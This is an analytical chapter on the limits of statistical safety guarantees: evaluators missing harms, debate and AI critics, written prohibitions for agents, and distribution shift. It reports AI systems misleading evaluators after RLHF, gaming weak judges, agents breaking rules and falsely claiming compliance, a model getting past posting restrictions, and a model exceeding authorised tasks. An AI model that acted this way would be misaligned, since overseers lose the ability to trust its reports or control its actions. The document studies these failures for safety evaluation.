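The earlier cases all rest on the assumption that users recognise a bad outcome when they see one. A doctor reading a glucose trace usually does, but someone checking a chatbot's legal advice, or a program it wrote, may not. A safety test in which people judge the replies therefore counts only the harm they notice.

### If people miss harms at random

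Suppose that a share R of a model's results is really bad, and that evaluators overlook a fraction m of the bad ones, with every bad result equally likely to escape. They then mark a share r = R(1 − m), so

R = r / (1 − m).

If people overlook half of the bad results, a certified rate of 2% means a true rate of 4%. This calculation assumes that nobody marks a harmless result as bad. If some people do, it overstates the harm, which is an error on the safe side.

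A user who knows m can allow for it by setting a lower tolerance. If people miss half of the bad results (m = 0.5), the user must set the tolerance at 1% to keep the true rate below 2%. By the rule for clean records, the user then needs about 300 results without a marked harm instead of 150.

Missed bad results have less effect on a comparison between two policies, as in the insulin study. Random misses shrink both rates by the same factor, so the better policy still looks better. If people miss half of the bad results, real rates of 4% and 3% appear as 2% and 1.5%, and confirming the difference takes about twice as many days.

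Random misses are therefore manageable, but the arithmetic is correct only if people miss the same fraction of the finished model's harms as they did when someone measured m.

### Wrong answers that look right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people approved a language model's wrong answers before and after RLHF, the training that rewards replies people are likely to prefer. They used two small models, now long out of date, and two tasks with known answers.

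In the reading task, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, which would take most people a quarter of an hour to read. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem. They could run the program and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

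People approved the models' answers more often after the models were trained, although the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The table shows how often people approved wrong answers to questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Its last two columns apply the formula above to a hypothetical measured rate of 2%.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training | True rate, using the old m | True rate, using the new m |
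|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 3.4% | 5.7% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 3.8% | 6.7% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 2.8% | 3.8% |

A developer who measured m before training and relied on it afterwards would have put the true rate too low in all three cases.

The programming task shows most clearly how this happened. Training rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests. After training, the model's wrong programs could pass every test a student wrote, whereas before training they typically failed the first one. Training also made the wrong programs harder to read. Students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and still made more mistakes.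 When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less.

Fluri, Chandna and Carroll later found serious flaws in the training, which they reported in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The software had cut the passages to 482 tokens, so the model usually lacked the text it needed to find the right answer, and the reward models were not given the passages at all. They corrected these flaws for one of the two reading set-ups, using a newer model, whose accuracy then rose during training. They did not repeat the human evaluation. The original researchers replied that many companies also truncate text, and that withholding the passage imitated human evaluators who have no time to check long sources.

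This makes it doubtful that ordinary RLHF has effects as large as those in the table. Still, the human measurements show that the miss rate can rise sharply when the training signal is poor, and a user without technical training would have difficulty noticing a poor signal. No one appears to have repeated the before-and-after comparison with human evaluators on models from 2025 or 2026.

### Why the correction fails

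The miss rate, m, can rise even if training doesn't encourage hidden harm. Suppose that 4% of a model's replies are harmful, half of them plainly and half in ways that nobody notices. Evaluators mark 2% of replies as harmful, so m is 50%. Developers then train the model on these marks until plain harm falls to 0.2%, while unnoticed harm stays at 2%. Evaluators now mark 0.2%, and correcting for the old m doubles this to 0.4%, but the true rate is 2.2%. The miss rate has risen to 91% because training removed only harm that people could see.

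The problem gets worse if people approve of replies whose harm they don't notice, as they will when they prefer a confident false answer to an honest "I don't know". If such replies grow from 2% to 6% of the total, the measured rate of harmful replies stays at 0.2% while the true rate rises to 6.2%.

More data would not correct for bad results that people miss, because a larger safety test only estimates the measured rate more precisely. Testing on held-out data doesn't help either if the same people mark it. A worse policy can also pass a comparison with the old one. If 4% of days are bad under the old policy and people notice half of them, the measured rate is 2%. If 6% are bad under the new policy but people notice only a fifth of them, the measured rate is 1.2%, and the new policy passes.

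An algorithm that picks the candidate with the fewest marked harms will tend to pick one whose harms are hard to see, even if it was never trained on human marks.

Someone therefore has to measure again, on the finished model, how often evaluators miss bad results. Experts can do this by examining a random sample of the results that ordinary evaluators passed, which takes far less of their time than marking every result. If they find nothing wrong in a sample of 300, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the passed results are bad, so the true rate of bad results is at most about one percentage point above the rate at which evaluators mark harm. The developer must draw a fresh sample after any further training, and the check can't detect harms that the experts also miss.

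### Plain, delayed, hidden and expert-only harms

How much of this a user has to worry about depends on the harm.

| Kind of harm | Example | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A day of low blood sugar on a glucose sensor | In the record that the user marks |
| Delayed | Organ damage from years of high blood sugar | In the patient, long after the user marks the record |
| Hidden | A software agent reports a booking that it never made | In a system that the user does not check |
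| Expert-only | A security hole in a program | In the record, but only a specialist can see it |

The simple correction sometimes works for delayed harms. If a lender marks its loans after a year and half of all defaults come later, m is 0.5, and the lender can learn this from old loans. But the correction fails if the new lending policy favours loans with low payments in the first year, because a larger share of defaults will then come after that year.

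A harm is hidden when the evaluator sees only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* describes how this leads people to give more positive feedback than the situation deserves. The equal-shares classifier in the university example also did hidden harm by turning away capable women.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined AI agents that told a user they had completed a task when an automated check showed they had failed. In a telecom setting where the simulated user could check the system's state independently, agents falsely reported success in only 3% of failures. The rate varied widely between models, and the paper treats the effect of the user's check as a hypothesis. If it holds for real users, giving people a way to check the system's state may help more than asking them to judge more carefully.

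Even people who work in a field can miss harms that take an expert to recognise. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites one study in which 45% of AI-written code samples failed security tests, and another in which developers rated such code as more secure than code written by people. If these developers were asked to mark insecure programs, the measured rate of insecure code would be low and would give a false sense of safety.

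### Whether help makes non-experts better judges

Much of the research on this question comes from scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems with more knowledge than they have. The results for non-experts are mixed.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4, a model from 2023, and then did about 20 minutes of online research. They knew that the AI was right most of the time. It was right on 75% of the questions, so accepting every answer would have scored 75%. Participants averaged 74%. Those who also received a list of AI-written questions to research averaged 73%, as did ten people who never saw the AI's answers.

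Doing research also made participants more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people took any support for one of the AI's claims as support for its conclusion. Giving evaluators more time therefore doesn't reliably help them notice harms, at least when they already know the AI's conclusion.

In an earlier study in the same paper, 192 people questioned an older AI model about similar problems. Some of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. Reading the arguments did not improve their accuracy overall, but it did help when the AI was wrong, which is when accuracy matters for detecting harm.

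Debate extends this idea by having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person decides which is right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known developments in science and technology, with three short turns for each side. Across all their experiments, 507 people without relevant expertise acted as judges. Each chose between two statements before and after the AI's arguments, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

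| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI adviser, arguing for an assigned answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one human judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate clearly moved people towards the truth, while a single adviser did not. The starting figures for debate are below 50% partly because the researchers made sure about half the participants held a false belief about the topic.

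However, 57.6% accuracy is too low to detect harm reliably. The figure is consistent with 53 correct answers from 92 people, and 92 coin tosses would land at least that far from an even split, in either direction, about one time in six. The weighted vote did better and would be easy to add to a safety test. Letting people discuss the case after the debate did not improve their accuracy further. People who said they were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgments were that confident.

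People did better on more familiar material. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges who followed debates about COVID-19 claims were right 70.1% of the time.

The best results come from a narrower task. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online participants, who were not selected for fact-checking skill, to check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The researchers compared them with an AI rater that could search the web.

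| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater, with people judging the 280 sentences it was least sure about | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the AI's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

The result in the last row depended on the AI assistant showing only evidence. When it also showed its conclusion and confidence, people relied on it too much. As participants gained practice, even the evidence alone stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate.

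Better presentation may also help. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people found errors in an AI's reasoning more accurately when they could step through it on screen than when they read it as plain text.

These studies show that software can improve ordinary people's judgement, but not enough for a safety test. Even the best combination in the fact-checking study got 8.7% of sentences wrong. An evaluator with that error rate can't confirm that a model does harm in fewer than 2% of cases, unless nearly all the errors are false alarms.

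### Instruments, specialists and AI critics

A defender of the Seldonian framework can reply that users don't have to recognise the harm themselves. An instrument, a specialist or another AI system can do that, while users still decide what to forbid and how much of it to tolerate.

The most convincing solution is an instrument that makes the harm easy to see. A sleeping patient can miss low blood sugar, but a glucose sensor records it, and the patient needs no medical or statistical training to see that a line has dropped below 70 mg/dL. Somebody had to choose the threshold and check the sensor, but only once for many users. Few harms have such an instrument, though, and none exists for a misleading legal argument.

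Specialists can recognise harms that only an expert would notice, and some hidden harms if they have access to the right records. The amount of work depends mostly on how rare the harm is. A security expert may need a few weeks to check 300 replies. Showing that a harm occurs in no more than 1 in 10,000 replies requires checking 30,000, which would occupy a whole team.

AI critics are much cheaper, and on the Gemini sentences the AI rater was more accurate than the people. They have also found real faults that other tools missed. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had fixed more than a hundred problems found by AI tools. But when Anthropic's Mythos model examined curl in May 2026, it reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities and the maintainers' review upheld only one, so it took specialists to identify the critic's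 false alarms.

Missing a harm is the more dangerous error in a safety test, and AI critics seem prone to it. When the three best small judge models in *SLMJury* (2026) made an error, 60% to 65% of the time they had accepted a wrong answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) found that AI judges overlook shortcuts in solutions to science problems that are too hard for the judges themselves. Their misses therefore also follow a pattern, becoming more frequent where a human user most needs help.

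Adding critics helps only if they make different mistakes. If three critics each miss 20% of harms independently, together they miss less than 1% of harms. If they share blind spots, together they still miss close to 20%. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of judges from one model family on one test, where 1 would mean they always err together. Mixing families did not make the errors independent. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a panel of three language models repeated 82 of 83 errors that a different judge model had made with high confidence.

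Debate, which helped people, is also less dependable with AI judges. Carro and colleagues found that it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%.

A model trained on a critic's verdicts can also learn to exploit the critic's errors. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained on the verdicts of a weaker AI judge soon did this, and a model with an even weaker judge did it faster. When a second AI player argued against each answer, the judge stayed accurate throughout training. This is the most encouraging result for AI critics, although the judge was an AI system and the experiment had to use tasks with known answers to show that debate worked. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research in which four kinds of oversight, including debate, succeeded less often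 as the supervised system grew stronger.

If users need others to recognise bad results for them, this also weakens Thomas and colleagues' claim that users need neither statistics nor detailed knowledge of the problem. The claim can be true for harms that anyone can recognise. But when only an expert can recognise a harm, doing so requires detailed knowledge of the problem. A doctor or a security engineer already has that knowledge, so for them the claim reduces to not needing statistics. A patient, or the child with the robot kit whom the 2017 paper counts among its users, has to rely on someone else.

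Relying on others is normal, as when patients trust laboratory results they could not check. But someone has to measure how much harm a laboratory or an AI critic overlooks, and measure it again whenever the model changes. A user who sees only "at most 2% harmful, with 95% confidence" cannot tell whether anyone has done this. The certificate would be less misleading if it also listed who or what judged the results and the share of bad results that this judge missed when specialists last checked the finished model.

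## Prohibitions written in ordinary language

Most people who steer an AI system today write a sentence such as "don't email anyone without asking me" and expect the system to comply. This is simpler than marking results as good or bad, which requires results to look at. Anyone can write such a sentence, and it can forbid something that has never happened. But software must then turn the sentence into a working restriction, and it can misinterpret the sentence or fail to apply it.

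### Learning to read a warning

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, built what they believed was the first benchmark for agents that learn under written prohibitions. In its simpler half, an agent moves around a 13-by-13 grid and collects objects for points. Some squares contain lava, water or grass. Each game comes with a one-sentence restriction, which may limit how often the agent enters lava, require a minimum distance from water, or forbid water once the agent has walked on grass.

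Paid online workers wrote 984 sentences for the grid and 2,381 for a simulated robot. The researchers told each worker what to forbid, so the sentences vary much more in wording than in content.

A neural network called the constraint interpreter takes the sentence and the agent's view of its surroundings, and outputs a mask showing which visible squares are forbidden and a limit on how many times the agent may enter them. If a sentence allows five steps on lava, the mask should mark every visible lava square and the limit should be 5. The policy receives the mask, the limit, and the number of visits to forbidden squares so far minus the limit. This difference is −2 after three steps on lava and +1 after six.

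Training has two stages. First, an agent moves at random while a cost function written by the researchers supplies the correct mask and limit for each sentence, and the interpreter learns to reproduce them. Then the policy learns to collect points while keeping the predicted violations, on average, within the predicted limit. For the main test, Yang and colleagues used new sentences and changed the task so that picking up a key subtracted three points instead of adding three.

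Their agent earned up to 11 times as much reward as the alternatives, which committed up to 1.8 times as many violations. They still described the benchmark as far from solved, and the results are now mainly of historical interest.

The method's dependence on labels still matters because someone had already written a formula for everything the sentences could forbid. A user could choose the words but not add a new kind of harm. In the new task, the agent's only penalties came from the interpreter's predictions, so nothing would have corrected a misread sentence. The cost model that stood in for human judgment of chatbot replies had the same weakness.

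### From a sentence to a formula

Language models remove the need to train an interpreter on labelled sentences. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026), a language model turns a plain description of what is unsafe into a short program that returns 1 for an unsafe situation and 0 otherwise. The model is prompted to be a little conservative and is allowed to count near misses as unsafe. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts a request not to bump into plants into a list of forbidden events, each of which triggers a penalty. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) proposes a similar conversion for systems that produce text, with rules such as "Do not reveal private data".

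To define a bad outcome, a Seldonian algorithm needs only a program that returns 0 or 1. A doctor could write that blood sugar must not fall below 70, a language model could turn that sentence into a program that marks each day 0 or 1, and the algorithm could run its safety test on the marks. This would supply the definitions in ordinary language that Thomas and colleagues left to future research in 2019. But the guarantee would apply to the program's definition, even if it differed from what the doctor wrote.

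The best evidence on how often such translations go wrong comes from temporal logic, a family of formal languages with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Engineers use it to state what a system must and must not do over time. Yang and colleagues' example, "Do not visit the lava before visiting the water", shows why translation is hard. An obvious formula is

(not lava) until water.

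In standard temporal logic, "until" also requires the agent to reach the water eventually, but Yang and colleagues' formula doesn't. An agent that never goes near lava or water satisfies their formula and violates the standard one, and the sentence alone isn't enough to determine which is right. *LTLGuard* (2026) describes the same difficulty with software requirements, where one sentence can have several plausible translations that are not equivalent.

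Other errors are plain mistakes. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. The model identified 98.5% of the basic statements that the formulas needed but struggled to combine them correctly. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), one requirement allowed the person who started a call to talk and everyone else only to listen. The generated formulas often covered only the speaker or only the listeners. A user who can't read the notation has no way to notice the omission.

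Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, found that a newer model, GPT-5.2, translated 48% of the sentences incorrectly when given twenty worked examples. This figure probably exaggerates the problem. The benchmark pairs 114 sentences with conflicting reference formulas, so no translator could get all of them right, and some errors concern conventions rather than logic. A smaller model that other researchers had trained for this kind of translation had an error rate of about 2%. But a hospital or household has no large collection of its own sentences paired with correct formulas to train such a model on.

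### Refusing to translate

Wang and colleagues also built a method that can decline to translate. It scores each translation in two ways:

1. A language model turns the formula back into English, and another compares the result with the original sentence.
2. The translator repeats its work five times, and the software checks how many of the formulas are equivalent.

The second check is not enough on its own, because 37.5% of the translations that the attempts agreed on were still wrong. The method therefore averages the two scores and accepts a translation only if the average passes a threshold.

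The threshold comes from sentences with known answers. If a calibration set has n sentences and a threshold would accept E wrong translations among them, the threshold is allowed when

(E + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the largest acceptable share of sentences that are both mistranslated and accepted. With 600 sentences and α at 10%, the threshold may let through at most 59 errors. The method uses the most permissive threshold that meets this condition, and if none does, it rejects every sentence.

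At that setting, the method accepted 34.7% of the sentences for one type of temporal logic and none for another, in which GPT-5.2 made more mistakes. This is the closest counterpart to No Solution Found among methods that start from a sentence, and it can mislead a lay user in the same way. The 10% is a share of all sentences, including the rejected ones. If the method accepts 34.7% of all sentences and gets 10% of all sentences wrong among those it accepts, then 29% of the accepted formulas are wrong.

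The guarantee is also weaker than a Seldonian one. It holds on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular threshold may accept errors on more than 10% of sentences, and no δ limits how often that happens. Designers could fix this by testing the chosen threshold on another 600 sentences. With δ at 5%, Hoeffding's margin would be five percentage points, so the threshold would pass if accepted errors made up no more than 5% of the new sentences. Experts would still have to write the correct formula for every sentence in both sets.

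### A constitution written by the public

Chatbot developers can use the sentences in training without first turning them into a formula. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public to write the rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

The 1,002 participants were US adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender, income and region, though the researchers excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. They used Polis, a website for large-scale deliberation, to vote on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and to add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that this kind of training could not fulfil, such as having the AI report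 crimes, which left 275 statements.

The software sorted participants into two groups by their votes, then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated probability that a member of one group would agree with it by the same estimate for the other group. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the score was 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. The researchers had chosen that cut-off to obtain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own list of principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a promising route to more democratic AI but warns that it is a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the probabilities softens this by preventing a large majority in one group from outvoting the other, but it does little for a minority whose members are spread across both groups.

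The researchers then reworded the statements for Constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model picks whichever of two replies better fits a written principle. These choices replace some of the human comparisons in ordinary RLHF. Each statement had to begin with "Choose the response that", so "AI should be respectful" became an instruction to choose the most respectful reply.

This rewording changes the meaning for someone who wants to forbid an outcome. One principle in the public's list is to prefer the reply "least likely to injure a human being". If both replies are dangerous, training still favours the less dangerous one, and no reply is ruled out. A rule that may have begun as a prohibition has become part of the objective. The researchers also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

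More than half of the public's principles encouraged good behaviour rather than naming bad outcomes, while Anthropic's list focused more on discouraging bad behaviour. The public also put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. About half of the concepts appeared in both lists.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each list and kept everything else the same.

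| Measure | Public's principles | Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people (Elo points) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people (Elo points) | 0 | 22 |

The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability. Huang and colleagues call the two models equivalent on harmlessness, but the 22-point gap between them was barely statistically significant. The gap is small, meaning raters would prefer the model trained on Anthropic's principles about 53% of the time.

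Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests measured whether either model followed its principles. According to *C3AI* (2025), nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a specific principle. A participant who wrote "The AI should never sexually harass users" could therefore learn that the statement had passed the vote, but not how often the finished model complied with it.

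### Agents with a rule in the way

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as email or a file system, to carry out a task over many steps. Users often leave it to work alone, so it has more opportunities to break a rule than a chatbot. Its actions also leave records that make violations easier to count.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models in 97 office scenarios. In every task with a rule, the agent could finish only by breaking it, for example by deleting mailboxes that a court case required the organisation to keep. The correct response was to do what it could, stop and report. In one version the user stated the rule, and in another the same rule appeared only in an internal document that the task pointed to. In a persistent condition, the agent was also told to see the task through and received up to six automatic reminders if it stopped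 early.

| Where the rule appeared | Runs that broke it, without persistence | Runs that broke it, with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| An internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

These rates would be lower in everyday work, where most tasks don't force a choice between the goal and a rule. They also varied widely between models. With persistence, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of the rules in documents, and gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%. The study included no proprietary models.

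The rows show that a rule was far more effective when the user stated it in their own words than when it was in a document. This is encouraging for users, although no user can repeat every rule in an organisation's documents. In one scenario, a research grant payment needed two signatures and had only one. Gemma 4 12B did not pay when the user had stated the rule, even after six reminders, but when the rule was in the document, the model paid after the second reminder and reported that it had followed the documentation.

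The agents had usually seen the rules they broke. In 98.3% of the violations of document rules with persistence, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used one of the organisation's work tools. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning. Lay participants in the fairness studies often misunderstood the rule they were asked to apply, but these agents could restate a rule and then break it, so asking an agent to confirm that it has understood a prohibition is a poor safeguard.

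The user can't rely on the agent's own report to reveal the harm, either. Lee and colleagues had a language model classify the final reports from 178 runs in which persistence had led to a violation. The agent falsely reported that it had complied in 60 of them and disclosed the violation in only 67.

### Users who ask why

A smaller study suggests that users can help without technical knowledge. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave agents three tasks that they could complete only by breaking a documented rule. Scripted users responded at each checkpoint, and the persistence instructions stayed in place. The table combines results from three open models.

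| User | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| No user, without persistence | 38.9% |
| No user, with persistence | 68.8% |
| Tells the agent that they trust it and to keep going | 65.3% |
| Asks whether the agent is confident in what it just did, and why | 41.7% |

The questions contained no hint about the rule, so anyone could ask them. For the one commercial model in the study, violations rose from none in 48 runs to 27.1% with persistence, and fell to 2.1% when the user asked questions. This suggests that a lay user's questions can offset much of the effect of persistence. However, the study has only three tasks, real users may not keep asking for hours, and the open models still broke the rule in about two runs out of five.

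An instruction to write down the reason for each decision also reduced violations, from 51.4% to 35.4% in the models tested with no user present, though a questioning user brought the rate down to 25.0%.

### Long tasks outside the benchmarks

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar problem in a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had told the model to post its results from a public benchmark only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The benchmark's instructions asked for a public posting, so the model spent about an hour getting past the restrictions in its way and posted the results publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

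Here the model followed the document over the user's instruction, whereas agents in Unfinished-Bench followed the user more reliably than the document. In both cases, the models may have tended to follow whichever instruction let them complete the task. A single incident can't confirm this, but it shows that a model won't always follow a rule the user states personally.

OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training them to remember kept them within their instructions for longer. The type of rule may matter too. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tested models from seven providers in 4,416 trials and found that in long contexts they followed rules about what not to do less reliably, but kept following rules about what to do. An instruction like "ask me before you delete anything"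 might therefore stay effective for longer than "don't delete anything".

After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, since each step can look harmless on its own. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI gives no counts, so outsiders can't estimate how often the monitor fails.

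In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to do and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model had improved on "model laziness", including giving up on hard tasks. These reports fit the experiments on persistence, in which agents less ready to stop broke more rules.

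Some harms occur because the user never thought to forbid them. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* described a professor who asked Anthropic's Claude to update page numbers in old lecture notes. Claude accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes, a harm few people would think to forbid in such a request. He later recovered the files from a backup.

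### Putting a limit behind the sentence

A prohibition in ordinary language can cover far more than the fairness expressions that users could type into the Seldonian interface. Anyone could write "never touch a player's hand" for the chess robot that broke a child's finger. But the user gets no stated probability of failure, and the model resolves any ambiguity in the sentence, usually without flagging it.

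One partial remedy is to turn the rules into checks that run outside the model and block actions that break them, much like the shields in reinforcement learning. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) did this with a benchmark's policy document, checking each action before the agent's tools carried it out. The checks would have caught attempted violations in 3% to 24% of episodes, depending on the model, and they never blocked an action that the benchmark's correct solutions required. They eliminated the violations that software could recognise from the state of the task, but did not stop actions with wrong details or a wrong purpose. Someone also has to translate the policy into checks, and may mistranslate it in the ways described above.

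Developers could also run a safety test on the user's prohibition itself. They would give it to the agent, run the agent on realistic tasks in a copy of the user's systems, and count violations. For many prohibitions, such as those against deleting a file or sending a message, software can count violations from the records, as it did in Unfinished-Bench, so nobody would have to notice the harm or trust the agent's report. By the rule for clean records, 59 runs without a violation would support a claim that the agent violates the prohibition in fewer than 5% of such tasks. If these runs were as long as the median persistent run in Unfinished-Bench, the agent would process about 55 million input tokens. The developer would bear that cost, and it would require no expertise from the user.

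If the agent failed the test, the result would be No Solution Found. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra resembles this, since the company tested a candidate, judged it inadequate and did not release it. But OpenAI set the standard itself. Rai and NDTV Profit report neither a tolerance nor a failure probability, so a user can't tell how often a model that passes would ignore a prohibition.

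## When conditions change after the safety test

A safety test covers only cases from the same source as its data. The failure probability δ allows for an unlucky sample from that source, but not for a change in the source itself. A larger test does not help, because more records from last year only make the estimate for last year more precise. The language model tests by Chittepu and colleagues have the same limit, since all their prompts come from one fixed distribution.

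### A model that passes and then breaks its limit

Suppose a university classifier predicts which applicants will reach an average grade of 3.0. The user has typed a constraint that the false negative rates for women and men must not differ by more than ten percentage points. The classifier misses 10% of capable applicants under 25, whether women or men. Among capable applicants over 25, it misses 10% of the men but 40% of the women.

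| | At the safety test | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Capable women under 25 | 800, of whom it overlooks 80 | 500, of whom it overlooks 50 |
| Capable women over 25 | 200, of whom it overlooks 80 | 500, of whom it overlooks 200 |
| False negative rate for women | 16% | 25% |
| False negative rate for men | 10% | 10% |
| Gap | 6 points | 15 points |

With 6,000 capable women and 6,000 capable men in the test data, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of about 9.8 points on the gap, so the classifier passes. Three years later, it treats each kind of applicant as it did before, but a larger share of the capable women are over 25. The gap is 30 points times that share, so the classifier breaks the 10-point limit once the share exceeds a third.

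Which changes matter depends on the limit. If the university received more applications from women and fewer from men, this gap would stay the same, because each rate is calculated within one gender. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) analyses a different change, in which the share of a group that succeeds rises or falls, but the mix of characteristics the classifier uses stays the same among those who succeed and among those who fail. The paper proves that equalized odds still holds after this change but demographic parity does not.

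For example, suppose a classifier predicts success for 80% of the students who will succeed and 20% of those who won't, in both genders. If half of each gender succeeds, it predicts success for 50% of each. If the women's success rate then rises to 70%, it predicts success for 62% of women, and the gap in positive predictions grows from 0 to 12 points. The paper also proves that, apart from degenerate cases, no useful classifier can satisfy demographic parity under two different sets of success rates. A user who picks a definition of fairness therefore also picks, probably without knowing it, which changes the guarantee can withstand.

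Such changes also occur in real data. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) applies income classifiers trained on 2014 data for US states to data from 2018. The change in data can increase violations of demographic parity and lower accuracy. The paper also calculates how much a violation can grow if the data change by no more than a given amount, which someone has to specify.

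### Stating how far the mix may move

In 2022, Giguere and colleagues designed Shifty, a family of Seldonian algorithms that accounts in advance for demographic shift. In this kind of shift, the shares of groups such as age groups or races change, but the makeup of each group stays the same. The user doesn't need data from the new population, only each group's new share, or a range if the exact share is unknown.

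If the university knows that half of the capable women will be over 25, the test can reweight the old records. It weights each older woman by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each younger woman by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, which gives the correct rate of 25%. As with RobinHood, reweighting widens the range of values, here by a factor of 2.5, so Hoeffding's inequality requires about six times as many records.

If the user can give only an interval for the mix, the model has to meet the limit for every mix inside it. With an interval of 10% to 30%, the worst gap is 9 points, and the classifier could still pass a safety test that uses a very large amount of data. With 10% to 50%, the worst gap is 15 points, so the algorithm has to find a classifier that treats older women better or return No Solution Found.

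Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, tried to reproduce the Shifty experiments with the original code. They summarise the original claim as saying that Shifty ensures fairness with high confidence after a demographic shift, and loses no performance if it has enough training data. The claim about performance cannot hold for every problem. In the résumé example, closing the gap with a single line raised the squared error by 50% even with unlimited data, and a fairness limit that must hold for many demographic mixes is at least as hard to meet as a limit for one.

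An admissions officer can probably give a sensible range for the share of older applicants, which is much easier than choosing a penalty weight. But the officer also has to guess which attribute will change, and the records have to include that attribute. If a new preparatory course changes what older applicants' exam scores mean, the guarantee can fail even if the range is correct.

### Effects that take years to appear

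A model can also change the lives of the people it judges. A bank might satisfy a fairness limit on its lending decisions and still leave a disadvantaged group with lower savings two years later, because some of the borrowers could not afford their loans. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, let the user limit such effects directly. Their algorithm, ELF, uses the constraint

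g(θ) = τ − E[I | group],

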